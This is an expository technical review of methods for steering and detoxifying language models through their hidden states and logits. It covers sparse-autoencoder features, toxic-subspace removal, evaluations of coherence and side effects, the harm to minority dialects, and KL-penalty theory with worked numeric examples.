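The simplest way to find a suitable v is to average the hidden states of texts with the attribute and subtract the average for texts without it. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) took their vectors from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the hidden state as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. They ran a string of profanities through the autoencoders, noted which features responded and discarded those whose published descriptions were unrelated to toxicity.

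Their basic method subtracts the vector of one toxic feature from every token's hidden state at one layer. A strength of 1 corresponds to the highest value the feature reached on the autoencoder's training text, so a strength of 2.5 moves the state by 2.5 times that amount.

The test used 1,199 prompts that often lead to toxic text. The open-source classifier Detoxify scored toxicity, and GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of 250 sampled texts as 0, 1 or 2. On GPT-2 small, steering at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above. But almost all the text was incoherent from a strength of 1.5, and incoherent text is unlikely to be toxic. On Gemma 2 2B, a newer and larger model from Google, toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, while coherence ratings stayed close to those of unedited text.

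It isn't clear why Gemma did so much better. It has many more weights than GPT-2 small, but it also uses a different type of autoencoder, and Goyal and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately. They found that accuracy on seven standard tests hardly changed in either model, dropping by about 6% at most. Since the same steering strength ruined GPT-2's writing, these tests evidently can't detect a loss of fluency.

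Setting a toxic feature to zero was gentler than subtracting a fixed amount. It lowered toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma, and affected fluency only moderately. Zeroing can remove only as much of the feature as is present, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can push the state far past zero in the opposite direction.

A larger autoencoder also made steering worse. Toxicity on Gemma was 0.062 higher on average with about 65,000 features than with 16,000, because the larger autoencoder had split broad toxic features into narrower ones. Steering with the sum of the narrower features' vectors reduced the gap to 0.01.

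### Removing a toxic subspace

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, found that switching off value vectors that raise the scores of toxic words does little to reduce toxicity. Switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 on GPT-2 medium and 0.04 on a small Qwen3 model. They argue that the remaining vectors can still combine to raise those scores, partly because some vectors that favour harmless words favour swearwords when their coefficient is negative.

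Their method, GLOSS, therefore removes directions instead of individual vectors. It compares the feed-forward outputs for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracts the main directions in which they differ at each layer. It then converts each direction into word scores and keeps the direction only if enough of its highest-scoring words are on a list of bad words. It condenses the remaining directions into a small set of perpendicular ones, d₁, d₂ and so on, which span the toxic subspace.

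The edit subtracts from each feed-forward output o whatever part of it lies along these directions:

o ← o − (o·d₁)d₁ − (o·d₂)d₂ − …

If o is (3, 4) and the only toxic direction is (0, 1), removing that direction leaves (3, 0). Duan and colleagues build this step into the model's weights once, which has the same effect as editing the output at every token but adds no time during generation. In their 2025 paper, the toxic subspace was small, with 4 of 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 medium and 45 of 4,096 in Mistral 7B.

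In GPT-2 medium, the edit lowered the toxicity score from 0.480 to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.3. The 2026 results cover newer models and include a control edit that removes a random subspace of the same size. Higher fluency scores are better.

| Model | Subspace removed | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.452 | 10.60 | 5.41 |
| Qwen3 8B | Toxic | 0.253 | 11.38 | 5.35 |
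| Qwen3 8B | Random | 0.462 | 13.83 | 4.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.427 | 9.71 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxic | 0.245 | 11.16 | 5.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.413 | 12.57 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 0.424 | 15.76 | 5.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Toxic | 0.228 | 17.37 | 4.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Random | 0.414 | 17.57 | 4.85 |

Removing the toxic subspace cut toxicity by about 45% in all three models and raised perplexity by 7 to 15%. The random control damaged the text at least as much but hardly changed toxicity, so damage to the model alone doesn't explain the drop in toxicity.

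Reading the directions as word scores also helped. Without the step that compares them with the list of bad words, toxicity on Qwen3 8B was 0.298 instead of 0.253, and perplexity rose to 15.24. However, using such a list favours directions linked to swearing and may miss politely worded hostility.

Duan and colleagues claim that all layers share the toxic directions, but one of their main arguments is weak. They added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer to the average state at the first and last layers, and the top-scoring words became swearwords. By the Wu identity, this would happen at any layer, because such a large addition outweighs the original state. They also found that the directions extracted from several middle and later layers are similar, which is better evidence but doesn't cover the early layers.

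The early layers behave differently. Starting the edit at layer 2 of Mistral 7B raised perplexity from 7.5 to 232, while starting it at layer 3 raised perplexity only to 9.7. A direction that favours swearwords when read through the output matrix may have a very different function in the early layers.

The toxicity scores cover only the first ten tokens of each continuation, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. The two papers also come from largely the same researchers, and none of the other studies discussed here has replicated the result.

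### Limiting an edit without a KL penalty

One way to limit damage to the text is to adapt the edit's strength to the input. Goyal and colleagues tried this by subtracting a toxic feature's vector only when the feature's activation exceeded a tenth of its maximum. One version applied the edit to the whole text if any token passed this threshold, and the other applied it only to the tokens that did.

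Both versions largely preserved GPT-2's fluency, even at strengths where constant steering had ruined it, but they removed less toxicity. Editing single tokens left GPT-2's toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than editing whole texts. On Gemma, both were nearly as effective as constant steering. However, editing whole texts at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5 noticeably increased the share of incoherent output.

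A threshold only turns the edit on or off. In-Distribution Steering is based on a finer rule, which chooses the strength so that the edited state stays within the range of ordinary hidden states. Suppose v has length 1 and h·v, the component of the state along v, normally lies between −4 and 4. A state with a component of 1 can then move by up to 3 in the direction of v, but a state with a component of 3 can move by only 1.

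Another remedy replaces the fixed addition with a move towards a target. If t is the desired component along v, the edit is

h ← h + λ(t − h·v)v

With λ = 1, the component becomes exactly t, and with λ = 0.5 it moves halfway to t. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. If two states have components of 0 and 5, adding 6 to each gives 6 and 11, while moving them to a target of 6 gives 6 for both. With a target of 0, the rule removes the component along v, as GLOSS does to the feed-forward outputs.

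The difference grows when the program edits several layers. Adding 6 at each of ten layers can push the component to 60. Moving the component towards a target of 6 instead adds very little at the second layer, because the component is already close to 6 by then. However, setting the component to the same value everywhere erases any information it carried, such as whether a rude remark is a quotation. Clamping is less drastic because it changes the component only when it falls outside a permitted range. With an upper limit of 2, a component of 5 becomes 2, but a component of 1 stays at 1.

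A third option is to restore the norm by rescaling the edited state to its original length. Suppose h has length 10 and the program adds a perpendicular vector of length 30. The sum has length 31.6, so after the next layer normalises it, the original content has only 32% of its usual size. Rescaling the sum to length 10 doesn't change this, because normalisation gives the same result for all vectors that point the same way, whatever their length.

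Restoring the norm preserves the influence of later layers. If the next layer adds a vector of length 5, that is half the length of the rescaled state but less than a sixth of the length of the state without rescaling. Later layers can therefore correct more of the edit, but most of the original content is already lost by the time they act. Clamping reduces that loss directly. If it limits the added component to length 5, the state has length 11.2 and the original content keeps 89% of its usual size.

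## What lower toxicity costs in coherence

Most of the studies so far tested one new method against a few others and used perplexity to check the text. In June 2026, Macocco and colleagues compared five ways of controlling a model on the same tests and had another language model judge the writing directly.

### Five methods on the same models

They used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and three sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion weights. Each model came in a pretrained version, which had only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

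Two of the five methods leave the hidden states alone. Prompting puts an instruction in front of the text, and fine-tuning briefly trains a small set of extra weights on examples. The other three are steering methods:

- Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the average difference between the model's activations on texts with and without the attribute.
- Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart and adds the direction that separates them.
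- Linear AcT rescales and shifts the activations so that their distribution on unwanted text matches the one on wanted text.

In the first task, concept injection, the model had to write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, after a generic prompt like "Tell a story". Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. In the second task, the model had to avoid toxic output after prompts meant to provoke it. The steering methods learned from 356 very toxic texts and 379 harmless ones, and fine-tuning used 455 toxic openings with harmless continuations.

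The judge, OLMo 2 32B, scored each text as 0, 1 or 2. On toxicity, it gave 172 of 200 texts the same score as the human raters and never differed from them by two points. On fluency, it also matched their scores about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for toxicity and 0.62 for fluency. Kappa is lower for fluency probably because most texts got the same fluency score as each other, which makes chance agreement more likely.

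Steering could get the pretrained models to write about a concept, but when it worked, the text was much less fluent and had little connection to the prompt. One continuation from Linear AcT repeats "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was both more fluent and more clearly about the concept.

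For toxicity, the order was reversed, and all three steering methods removed more of it than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin. This may be because a prompt that provokes toxic text can counteract an instruction to be polite, while a steering edit acts on the hidden states whatever the prompt contains. The instructions were simple, though, and Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that automatically optimised prompts might do better.

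The fluency scores come from the concept experiments, so they don't show how much removing toxicity reduced fluency. The loss may well be smaller for toxicity, because many prompts have a harmless continuation that is nearly as likely as the toxic one, whereas a model that has to mention carrots in every story must depart from almost everything it would otherwise write. This is a guess, and it is least convincing for prompts that people wrote to provoke abuse.

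The instruction-tuned models were hard to steer. Steering barely increased how much their text was about the target concept, and most of the text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. The steering methods therefore can't be credited for these models' high fluency scores. Toxicity fell less in these models than in the pretrained ones. Larger models were also harder to steer. Each method was tested at only one setting per model, so a higher control strength might have had more effect.

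### Why perplexity misses the damage

Macocco and colleagues also compared the judge's fluency scores with measures that need less computation. They averaged each measure over all the texts from each of 48 combinations of model and method, then calculated rank correlations between the averages. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the 48 combinations in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. A separate model, OLMo 2 13B, computed the perplexity, so models' tendency to favour their own output can't explain this result.

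Some of their example texts show what goes wrong:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Repetitive text can have a lower, and so better, perplexity than coherent text. After a few repetitions, a language model can predict the next word almost with certainty, so each further repetition lowers the average. If the first 20 tokens of a 100-token text have a perplexity of 20 each, and the other 80 repeat them with a perplexity of 1.1 each, the whole text has a perplexity of about 2, compared with 20 for a text that stays at 20 throughout.

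A few misplaced words raise perplexity only slightly. If one token in the ordinary 100-token text has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the text's perplexity rises only from 20 to 21.3. Because repetition lowers perplexity, an edit that inserts a few misplaced words and also causes some repetition can easily leave perplexity unchanged.

Good writing can also have high perplexity, because fluent phrases can be hard to predict. The fine-tuned models, for example, wrote in an ornate style, and one compared a sound to a sock sliding across a drawer.

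Among the measures that take little compute, the type-token ratio predicted fluency best, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This ratio is essentially Distinct-1 calculated for one text at a time. It works well here because steering mostly caused repetition. It would be much less useful for edits that damage grammar without repeating words, because a random jumble of different words would get a perfect ratio of 1.

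The correlation is across different models and methods, so in the older results perplexity could still track the damage as one method gets stronger on one model, at least until the text starts to repeat. A very large increase in perplexity, like GeDi's at high strength, is still a warning, especially if human ratings fall too.

A small increase in perplexity, however, is weak evidence that the text is still good. PPLM's sentiment edits left perplexity almost unchanged while human fluency ratings fell by three quarters of a point. Without human ratings or a measure of repetition, the modest increases reported for DExperts, LM-Steer and the hand-picked value vectors don't show that the text stayed nearly as good. Small differences in perplexity between these methods are even weaker evidence that one produces better text than another.

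The same caution applies to *Whispering Experts*, in which Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) adjust each neuron in proportion to how well it distinguishes toxic from harmless text. They report up to 2.2 times less toxicity, with perplexity rising by only 0.72. They also found that the models kept their common-sense abilities, but a loss of coherence may not show up in tests of ability either.

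### Direct ratings of coherence

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, and talking like a pirate or Marie Curie. They added a steering vector at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers' coherence and relevance to the question from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted.

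These averages cover all trials. Coherence fell steadily as the strength rose and approached zero at the highest strengths. If those settings count towards the 49.3, the figure reflects the range of strengths as much as the effect of steering, and a well-chosen strength would reduce coherence less.

The loss of coherence also depended on the behaviour. For personality traits, steering expressed the target slightly better than prompting the same model did (90.8 against 87.9). For public figures, it was far worse than prompting (51.4 against 89.1), presumably because a vector can change the model's manner but can't supply facts about a person such as Marie Curie. Vectors computed from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before the text became incoherent.

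As the steering strength rose, the behaviour became more pronounced and then faded, because incoherent text can't express a personality. Toxicity scores, by contrast, can keep improving after the text has become useless, as they did for GPT-2 small with sparse-autoencoder features. Toxicity was not among the 50 behaviours, so the coherence figures don't directly apply to it.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined in *Steering at the Source* whether the usual tests would have revealed such a loss. They steered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, and GPT-4.1 mini rated coherence from 0 to 100.

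On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths where the text had disintegrated. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, scores declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. Perplexity roughly followed the loss of coherence on Llama. On Qwen, however, it rose about equally whether a persona was amplified or suppressed, although amplifying destroyed coherence much faster.

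MMLU's insensitivity comes from its multiple-choice format. The model only has to score the correct letter above three others, and it never writes a passage in which one bad word could lead to another.

The experiment also shows that instruction-tuned models don't always resist steering, since these models adopted the personas. Izawa and colleagues tried a range of strengths, whereas Macocco and colleagues used one setting per method. The target may matter too, because a model can be more humorous and still answer the user's question, but it often can't answer the question while talking about carrots.

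### Side effects in coherent text

Steering may change a text in unintended ways even when the text stays coherent. Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that researchers rarely check whether steering also changes properties other than the intended one, especially closely related behaviours.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran such a check for 67 behaviours on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. For each steering vector, they first found the range of strengths that produced no degenerate text. They then steered one behaviour at a time within that range and had a language model score the output for all 67.

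Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of pairs, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation in these side effects came from a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse.

Two traits can have opposite side effects on each other. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector that has little in common with the model's refusal direction may therefore still change how often the model refuses harmful requests.

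Ong and colleagues therefore developed a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. It uses only unsteered text:

predicted side effect = r · (Wv)

Here v is the steering vector. The matrix W estimates how a change at the edited layer will appear four or five layers later, and r is a linear probe that detects the other behaviour at that later layer. Steering is expected to amplify the other behaviour if the result is positive and suppress it if the result is negative.

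For the largest tenth of predicted side effects, the forecast had the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. That is accurate enough to help decide which side effects to test first, but not to replace testing. The forecast was worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other vectors, although that average requires steering the model first.

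### Harm that averages hide

Average perplexity can hide large increases on some kinds of text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared how detoxification affected different kinds of English. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on text that mentions minority identities. For GeDi, the gap grew with the control strength. These figures measure how well the edited model predicts human-written text, so repetition in its own output can't distort them.

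If one text in 20 mentions a minority identity, the average increase over all 20 is 2.2-fold, barely more than the 2.1-fold increase for the other 19. The average therefore obscures the larger increase for the text that mentions a minority identity.

Xu and colleagues attribute it to misleading correlations in the toxicity data the methods learn from. Abusive comments often mention minorities, so a classifier may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. Steering based on this error then changes what the model writes.

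Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a", and the classifier estimates a 0.9 probability that the text is harmless if the next word is "teacher", but only 0.6 if it is "Muslim". Neither continuation is toxic. Under GeDi's weighting rule, the odds of "Muslim" against "teacher" fall by a third at a control strength of 1. At a strength of 10, they fall to less than 2% of their original value, since (0.6/0.9)^10 ≈ 0.017. A moderate classifier error then almost eliminates "Muslim" as a possible next word in this context.

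The same problem can arise with dialect. If the classifier rates African-American English as more toxic than it is, steering makes the model less likely to continue a text in the user's dialect. If a classifier with the same bias is then used to measure the result, it will score this loss as a reduction in toxicity.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also found that detoxified models were worse at modelling texts about marginalised groups and texts in those groups' dialects. After strong detoxification, they found, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it still scored a text as highly toxic.

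Some of this disagreement is expected. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. If half of a model's texts are toxic, 94% of the flagged texts are toxic. If steering reduces the toxic share to 2%, only 25% of the flagged texts are. After that, the model can improve its score mostly by avoiding harmless texts that the classifier misjudges, which are disproportionately about minorities or written in their dialects.

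Both studies are from 2021, and their figures may not apply to current models. But recent data still contains the misleading correlations. In SWAI's 2026 toxicity table, harmless words such as "woman" count as signs of toxicity. A newer base model may write better sentences, but edits based on this table still steer it away from those words.

### Where the incoherence comes from

Much of the damage from editing word scores occurs because a high control strength makes function words too unlikely, which causes attribute collapse. The Air-Decoding results support this explanation, because perplexity stopped rising once Zhong and colleagues compressed the attribute weights.

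Steering hidden states tends to fail in another way. The sentence about being a carrot is grammatical and has all its function words, but the text never moves past it. Macocco and colleagues found that successful concept injection changed the mix of parts of speech. They attribute the change to texts that repeat the target concept, so it is not separate evidence that the edit suppressed function words.

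A more likely cause here is that the edit produces hidden states unlike those the model normally computes, and the later layers process them poorly. In the GLOSS experiments, even removing a random subspace damaged the text, so an edit can do harm just by disturbing the hidden states, without favouring any attribute word.

Izawa and colleagues argue that adding a vector to the hidden state also amplifies things unrelated to the persona, because the hidden state mixes information from all earlier layers. So they steered only the three attention heads in one layer that contribute most to the persona vectors. They then compared how strongly each method could express or suppress a persona while keeping coherence at 80 or above.

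When humour was amplified in Qwen, the average score under this condition was 61 with the three heads and 18 with the usual edit to the hidden state. Steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, including all six Llama tests of suppressing a persona, the task most like detoxification. A more precise edit can therefore make the same change in behaviour with much less loss of coherence.

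It is less certain that unusual hidden states explain the difference. Izawa and colleagues call a direction out-of-distribution when it leads to behaviour that the model rarely shows, such as an evil persona. This definition does not measure how far the edited states are from ordinary ones. Their coherence rating also penalises hallucinations and confusion, so some personas can lower the score before the writing itself breaks down.

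The third cause is that the model predicts each new token from the text it has already generated, including its mistakes. The carrot text had low perplexity under OLMo 2 13B, which was not steered, so even an unedited model assigns high probability to a loop continuing once it has begun. This explains why a text stays broken, but not what causes the first repetitions.

The damage also seems to occur early. When Macocco and colleagues let the continuations run to 300 tokens instead of 100, their measures hardly changed, which would be surprising if errors kept accumulating. The two PPLM samples that stayed readable when the program stopped editing after 20 tokens suggest that an edit does less harm if it ends before a loop begins, but they are only two samples. A better test would be to switch off the edit at the first repeated phrase in many texts. Most texts should recover if the continuing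 edit is the main cause of the damage, but keep repeating themselves if the main cause is the text already written.

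## How a KL penalty limits an edit

With a KL penalty like the one in PPLM, a stronger edit scores better overall only if it raises the attribute score by more than it raises the penalty for diverging from the base model.

### The objective and its solution

Let p be the base model's distribution over the next word, q the edited one and r(v) the reward for choosing the word v. The program looks for the q that maximises

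(average of r(v) under q) − λ × KL(q ‖ p)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best q always picks whatever has the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They write about reinforcement learning, which trains a model's weights to earn more reward, but the mathematics is the same for an edit. Collapse would occur even with a perfect reward function, because the objective gives no credit for variety.

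With a positive λ, the solution is

q*(v) = p(v) × exp( r(v)/λ ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. To check this, take the logarithm and solve for the reward, which gives r(v) = λ ln( q*(v)/p(v) ) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

sum over v of q(v) × [ r(v) − λ ln( q(v)/p(v) ) ] = λ ln Z − λ × KL(q ‖ q*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and the last divergence is zero only when q equals q*. So only q* maximizes the objective, and choosing any other distribution lowers it by λ times that distribution's divergence from q*.

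Suppose the reward is 1 for attribute words and 0 for all others. The solution multiplies the probability of each attribute word by exp(1/λ) before normalising, which is the same as adding 1/λ to its logit. Adding a fixed bias to these logits therefore exactly solves a KL-penalised objective for a single step.

In the first example with "The painting", a bias of 2 raised the probability of "good" from 0.06 to 0.32. That is the best edit for λ = 0.5, as a comparison with other biases confirms:

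| Bias on "good" | Probability of "good" | KL divergence | Objective at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.67 | −0.06 |

The objective also limits how far the best edit can move. The unedited model has no KL penalty, so its score is the base model's average reward, and the best edit must score at least as high. The best edit's divergence is therefore at most its gain in average reward divided by λ. With a reward between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the divergence is at most 2 nats per step. With PPLM's coefficient of 0.01, the bound would be 100 nats, which is no limit in practice.

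Korbak and colleagues read the solution as Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence from the reward, and q* is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of an attribute weight, P(a | x, v), then at λ = 1 the solution is exactly Bayes' rule as FUDGE uses it. At other values of λ, the solution raises the attribute weight to the power 1/λ, so the control strength w from the classifier methods is 1/λ. GeDi's usual strength of 30 corresponds to a λ of about 0.03. Although these methods never compute a KL divergence, raising their control strength has the same effect as weakening a KL penalty.

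On this reading, steering means choosing a target distribution, through the reward and λ, and then separately choosing a way to sample from it or from something close to it. The text can be poor because the target is bad or because the edit doesn't match the target closely enough. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on how to choose settings such as λ.

### Rewards for finished texts

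Whether a text is positive or toxic usually depends on the whole text. The solution still holds if v stands for a complete text instead of a word, but a language model has to choose one word at a time. The probability of the next word under q* is the total over all the ways the text could continue:

q*(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) × average of exp( reward of the finished text / λ )

The average is over the texts that the base model would write after x followed by v. A program can't compute it exactly because there are too many possible texts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion continuations of just two tokens.

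An edit that ignores how the text will continue can push it the wrong way. Take the prompt "The film was not", a reward of 1 for a positive finished text, and λ = 0.5. Suppose the base model finishes with a positive text 10% of the time after "good" and 70% of the time after "bad". The averages of exp(reward/λ) are 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.4 ≈ 1.6 for "good" and 0.3 + 0.7 × 7.4 ≈ 5.5 for "bad", so the solution favours "bad" by a factor of more than three. A bias on positive words would instead favour "good" by a factor of 7.4.

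The remedy is to train a second model to forecast the reward from an unfinished text. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call this forecast a value function and write V(x, v) for the reward that the base model would earn on average after choosing v. They apply the KL penalty to each step separately, and the solution becomes

q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) × exp( V(x, v)/λ )

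This is a logit bias again, but it depends on both the word and the text so far.

The stepwise rule averages the reward before exponentiating it, so it differs from the whole-text solution. Suppose one word always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both average 0.5, so at λ = 0.5 the stepwise rule multiplies both words' probabilities by exp(1), or about 2.7. The whole-text solution multiplies the second word's probability by 4.2, because it gives extra weight to the chance of a reward of 1. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive than the one for whole texts.

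They describe two ways to learn the forecast. One follows FUDGE and trains a model to predict the final reward from every prefix of a text. In theory this gives the right forecast if the base model wrote the training texts. FUDGE's own classifier was trained on labelled texts instead, so it forecasts how those texts tend to continue, which may differ from how the base model would continue them. The other uses the fact that the forecast for an unfinished text must equal the average of the forecasts after one more word, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It can learn from existing texts because it needs the base model only for those probabilities.

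### The order of the two distributions

The penalty uses KL(q ‖ p), which weights each log-ratio by the edited model's probabilities. Suppose an edit raises a word's probability from one in a million to 0.1 and scales the other words down to make room. The word contributes 0.1 × ln(100,000), or 1.15 nats, and the other words lower the total to 1.06. With the distributions swapped, KL(p ‖ q) is only 0.11, because the word's log-ratio now has a weight of one in a million. Almost all of the 0.11 comes from the other words' slight loss of probability.

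A penalty on KL(q ‖ p) therefore makes it expensive to use words that the base model considers nearly impossible. A penalty on KL(p ‖ q) makes it expensive to give up words that the base model would use, and it rules out banning any word completely. The difference matters most at positions where attribute words don't fit. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best distribution under the second kind of penalty:

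q(v) = λ × p(v) / ( c − r(v) )

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for attribute words and λ = 1/3, the two penalties lead to very different edits:

| Base probability of attribute words | After the edit, penalty on KL(q ‖ p) | After the edit, penalty on KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.67 |

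Under the usual KL penalty, attribute words stay improbable wherever the base model gives them low probability. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would give these words two thirds of the probability at every position where they don't fit, which would ruin the grammar.

The protection comes from multiplying by p(v). A word with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very unlikely word needs a very large reward to become likely. This is the main reason to use the penalty if you want grammatical text. *SAGE* (2026), which concerns training models to reason, treats the same property as a drawback because it keeps a model from exploring unusual solutions.

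There is also a practical reason for this order. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that KL(q ‖ p) can be estimated from texts the edited model writes, whereas KL(p ‖ q) requires texts from the base model. KL(p ‖ q) is therefore easier to use when the base model has written all the training text in advance.

### What a logit bias costs

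The cost of a bias follows from the formula for KL divergence. If a bias of d raises the total probability of the attribute words from m to m′, then

KL(q ‖ p) = m′ × d − ln( 1 − m + m·exp(d) )

For m = 0.05 and d = 3, m′ is 0.51 and the KL divergence is 1.54 − 0.67 = 0.87 nats. For m = 0.001 and the same d, m′ is 0.02 and the KL divergence is 0.04 nats. The divergence is about 20 times as large where attribute words fit, because the same bias changes the choice of word much more often there.

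No other edit that reaches the same m′ has a smaller KL divergence. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into three parts. The first depends only on the totals m and m′, the second on how the edit redistributes probability among the attribute words, and the third on how it redistributes probability among all the others. A uniform bias preserves the proportions within both groups, so the last two parts are zero.

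If the edit instead gave the whole 0.51 to a single attribute word with a base probability of 0.01, the KL divergence would rise by 0.51 × ln(0.05/0.01), or 0.83 nats, and nearly double. The penalty therefore encourages varied wording over repeating one word, at least within a single step.

For small edits there is a simpler formula, which later methods rely on. The divergence is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, where each word counts in proportion to its base probability. In the example, the change is 3 for words with a total probability of 0.05 and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 9 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.43 and half of it is 0.21. The true cost is 0.87, four times as much. For m = 0.05, the approximation compares with the exact cost as follows:

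| Bias | Exact KL divergence | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.00024 |
| 0.5 | 0.0080 | 0.0059 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 2.68 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 9.50 |

The approximation is good at a bias of 0.1 but a quarter too low at 0.5. At very high biases it is far too high, because the true divergence levels off at −ln m, or 3.0 nats, once the model always picks an attribute word. For small edits, KL(p ‖ q) has the same approximation, so the order of the two distributions barely matters.

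### Minimally Invasive Steering

A KL penalty on whole texts applies to the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over the texts that the edited model writes. The divergences add up because a text's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

For example, suppose attribute words have a base probability of 0.05 at one position in a passage and 0.001 at 20 others. A bias of 3 adds 0.87 nats of KL divergence at the first position and 0.80 nats across the other 20 combined, even though those 20 have a 33% chance of producing at least one misplaced word.

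This sum is hard to minimise directly. An edit at one position changes the words chosen there, which changes the model's input at every later position. Estimating this indirect effect requires sampling texts, and the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, replace the sum with the small-edit approximation. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u_t to the final hidden state at each position t and optimises these vectors anew for each prompt. The vector changes the logits by Wu_t, where W is the output matrix, and half the variance of these changes is

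½ × u_t · (F_t u_t), with F_t = Wᵀ( diag(p) − p pᵀ )W

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of base probabilities. F_t is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a distribution changes when its parameters change slightly.

A plain penalty on the length of u_t doesn't account for this effect on the words. In a vocabulary of only "of" and "good", with the columns (1.2, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) from before, the edit (0.3, 1.1) raises both logits by 1.02, so the probabilities don't change. The edit (1.1, −0.3) has the same length but raises the logit of "of" by 1.14 and lowers that of "good" by 0.16, which multiplies the odds of "of" by 3.7. The length penalty is the same for both edits, while the Fisher penalty is zero only for the first.

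MISVO starts with all the vectors at zero and repeats the following steps:

1. Sample several complete responses from the steered model, 16 or 32 in the experiments.
2. Score each response and subtract the average score of the others in the batch.
3. At each position, compute a direction g_t that raises the logits of tokens from responses with above-average scores and lowers those of tokens from responses with below-average scores.
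4. Update the vector for that position:

u_t ← u_t + η × ( g_t − λ F_t u_t )

The step size η was 0.1 and λ was 1. The second term shrinks the edit, most strongly in directions that change the word probabilities a lot. The program estimates each F_t once, averaging over the texts in the first batch, because that batch comes from the unedited model. After 16 or 32 rounds, it returns the best-scoring response from any round.

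Entesari and colleagues prove that for small edits, the gradient of their penalty closely matches that of the true KL divergence. Halving the size of an edit cuts the gradient's error to about a quarter. They note that the proof gives no guarantee for large edits or over many rounds of updates.

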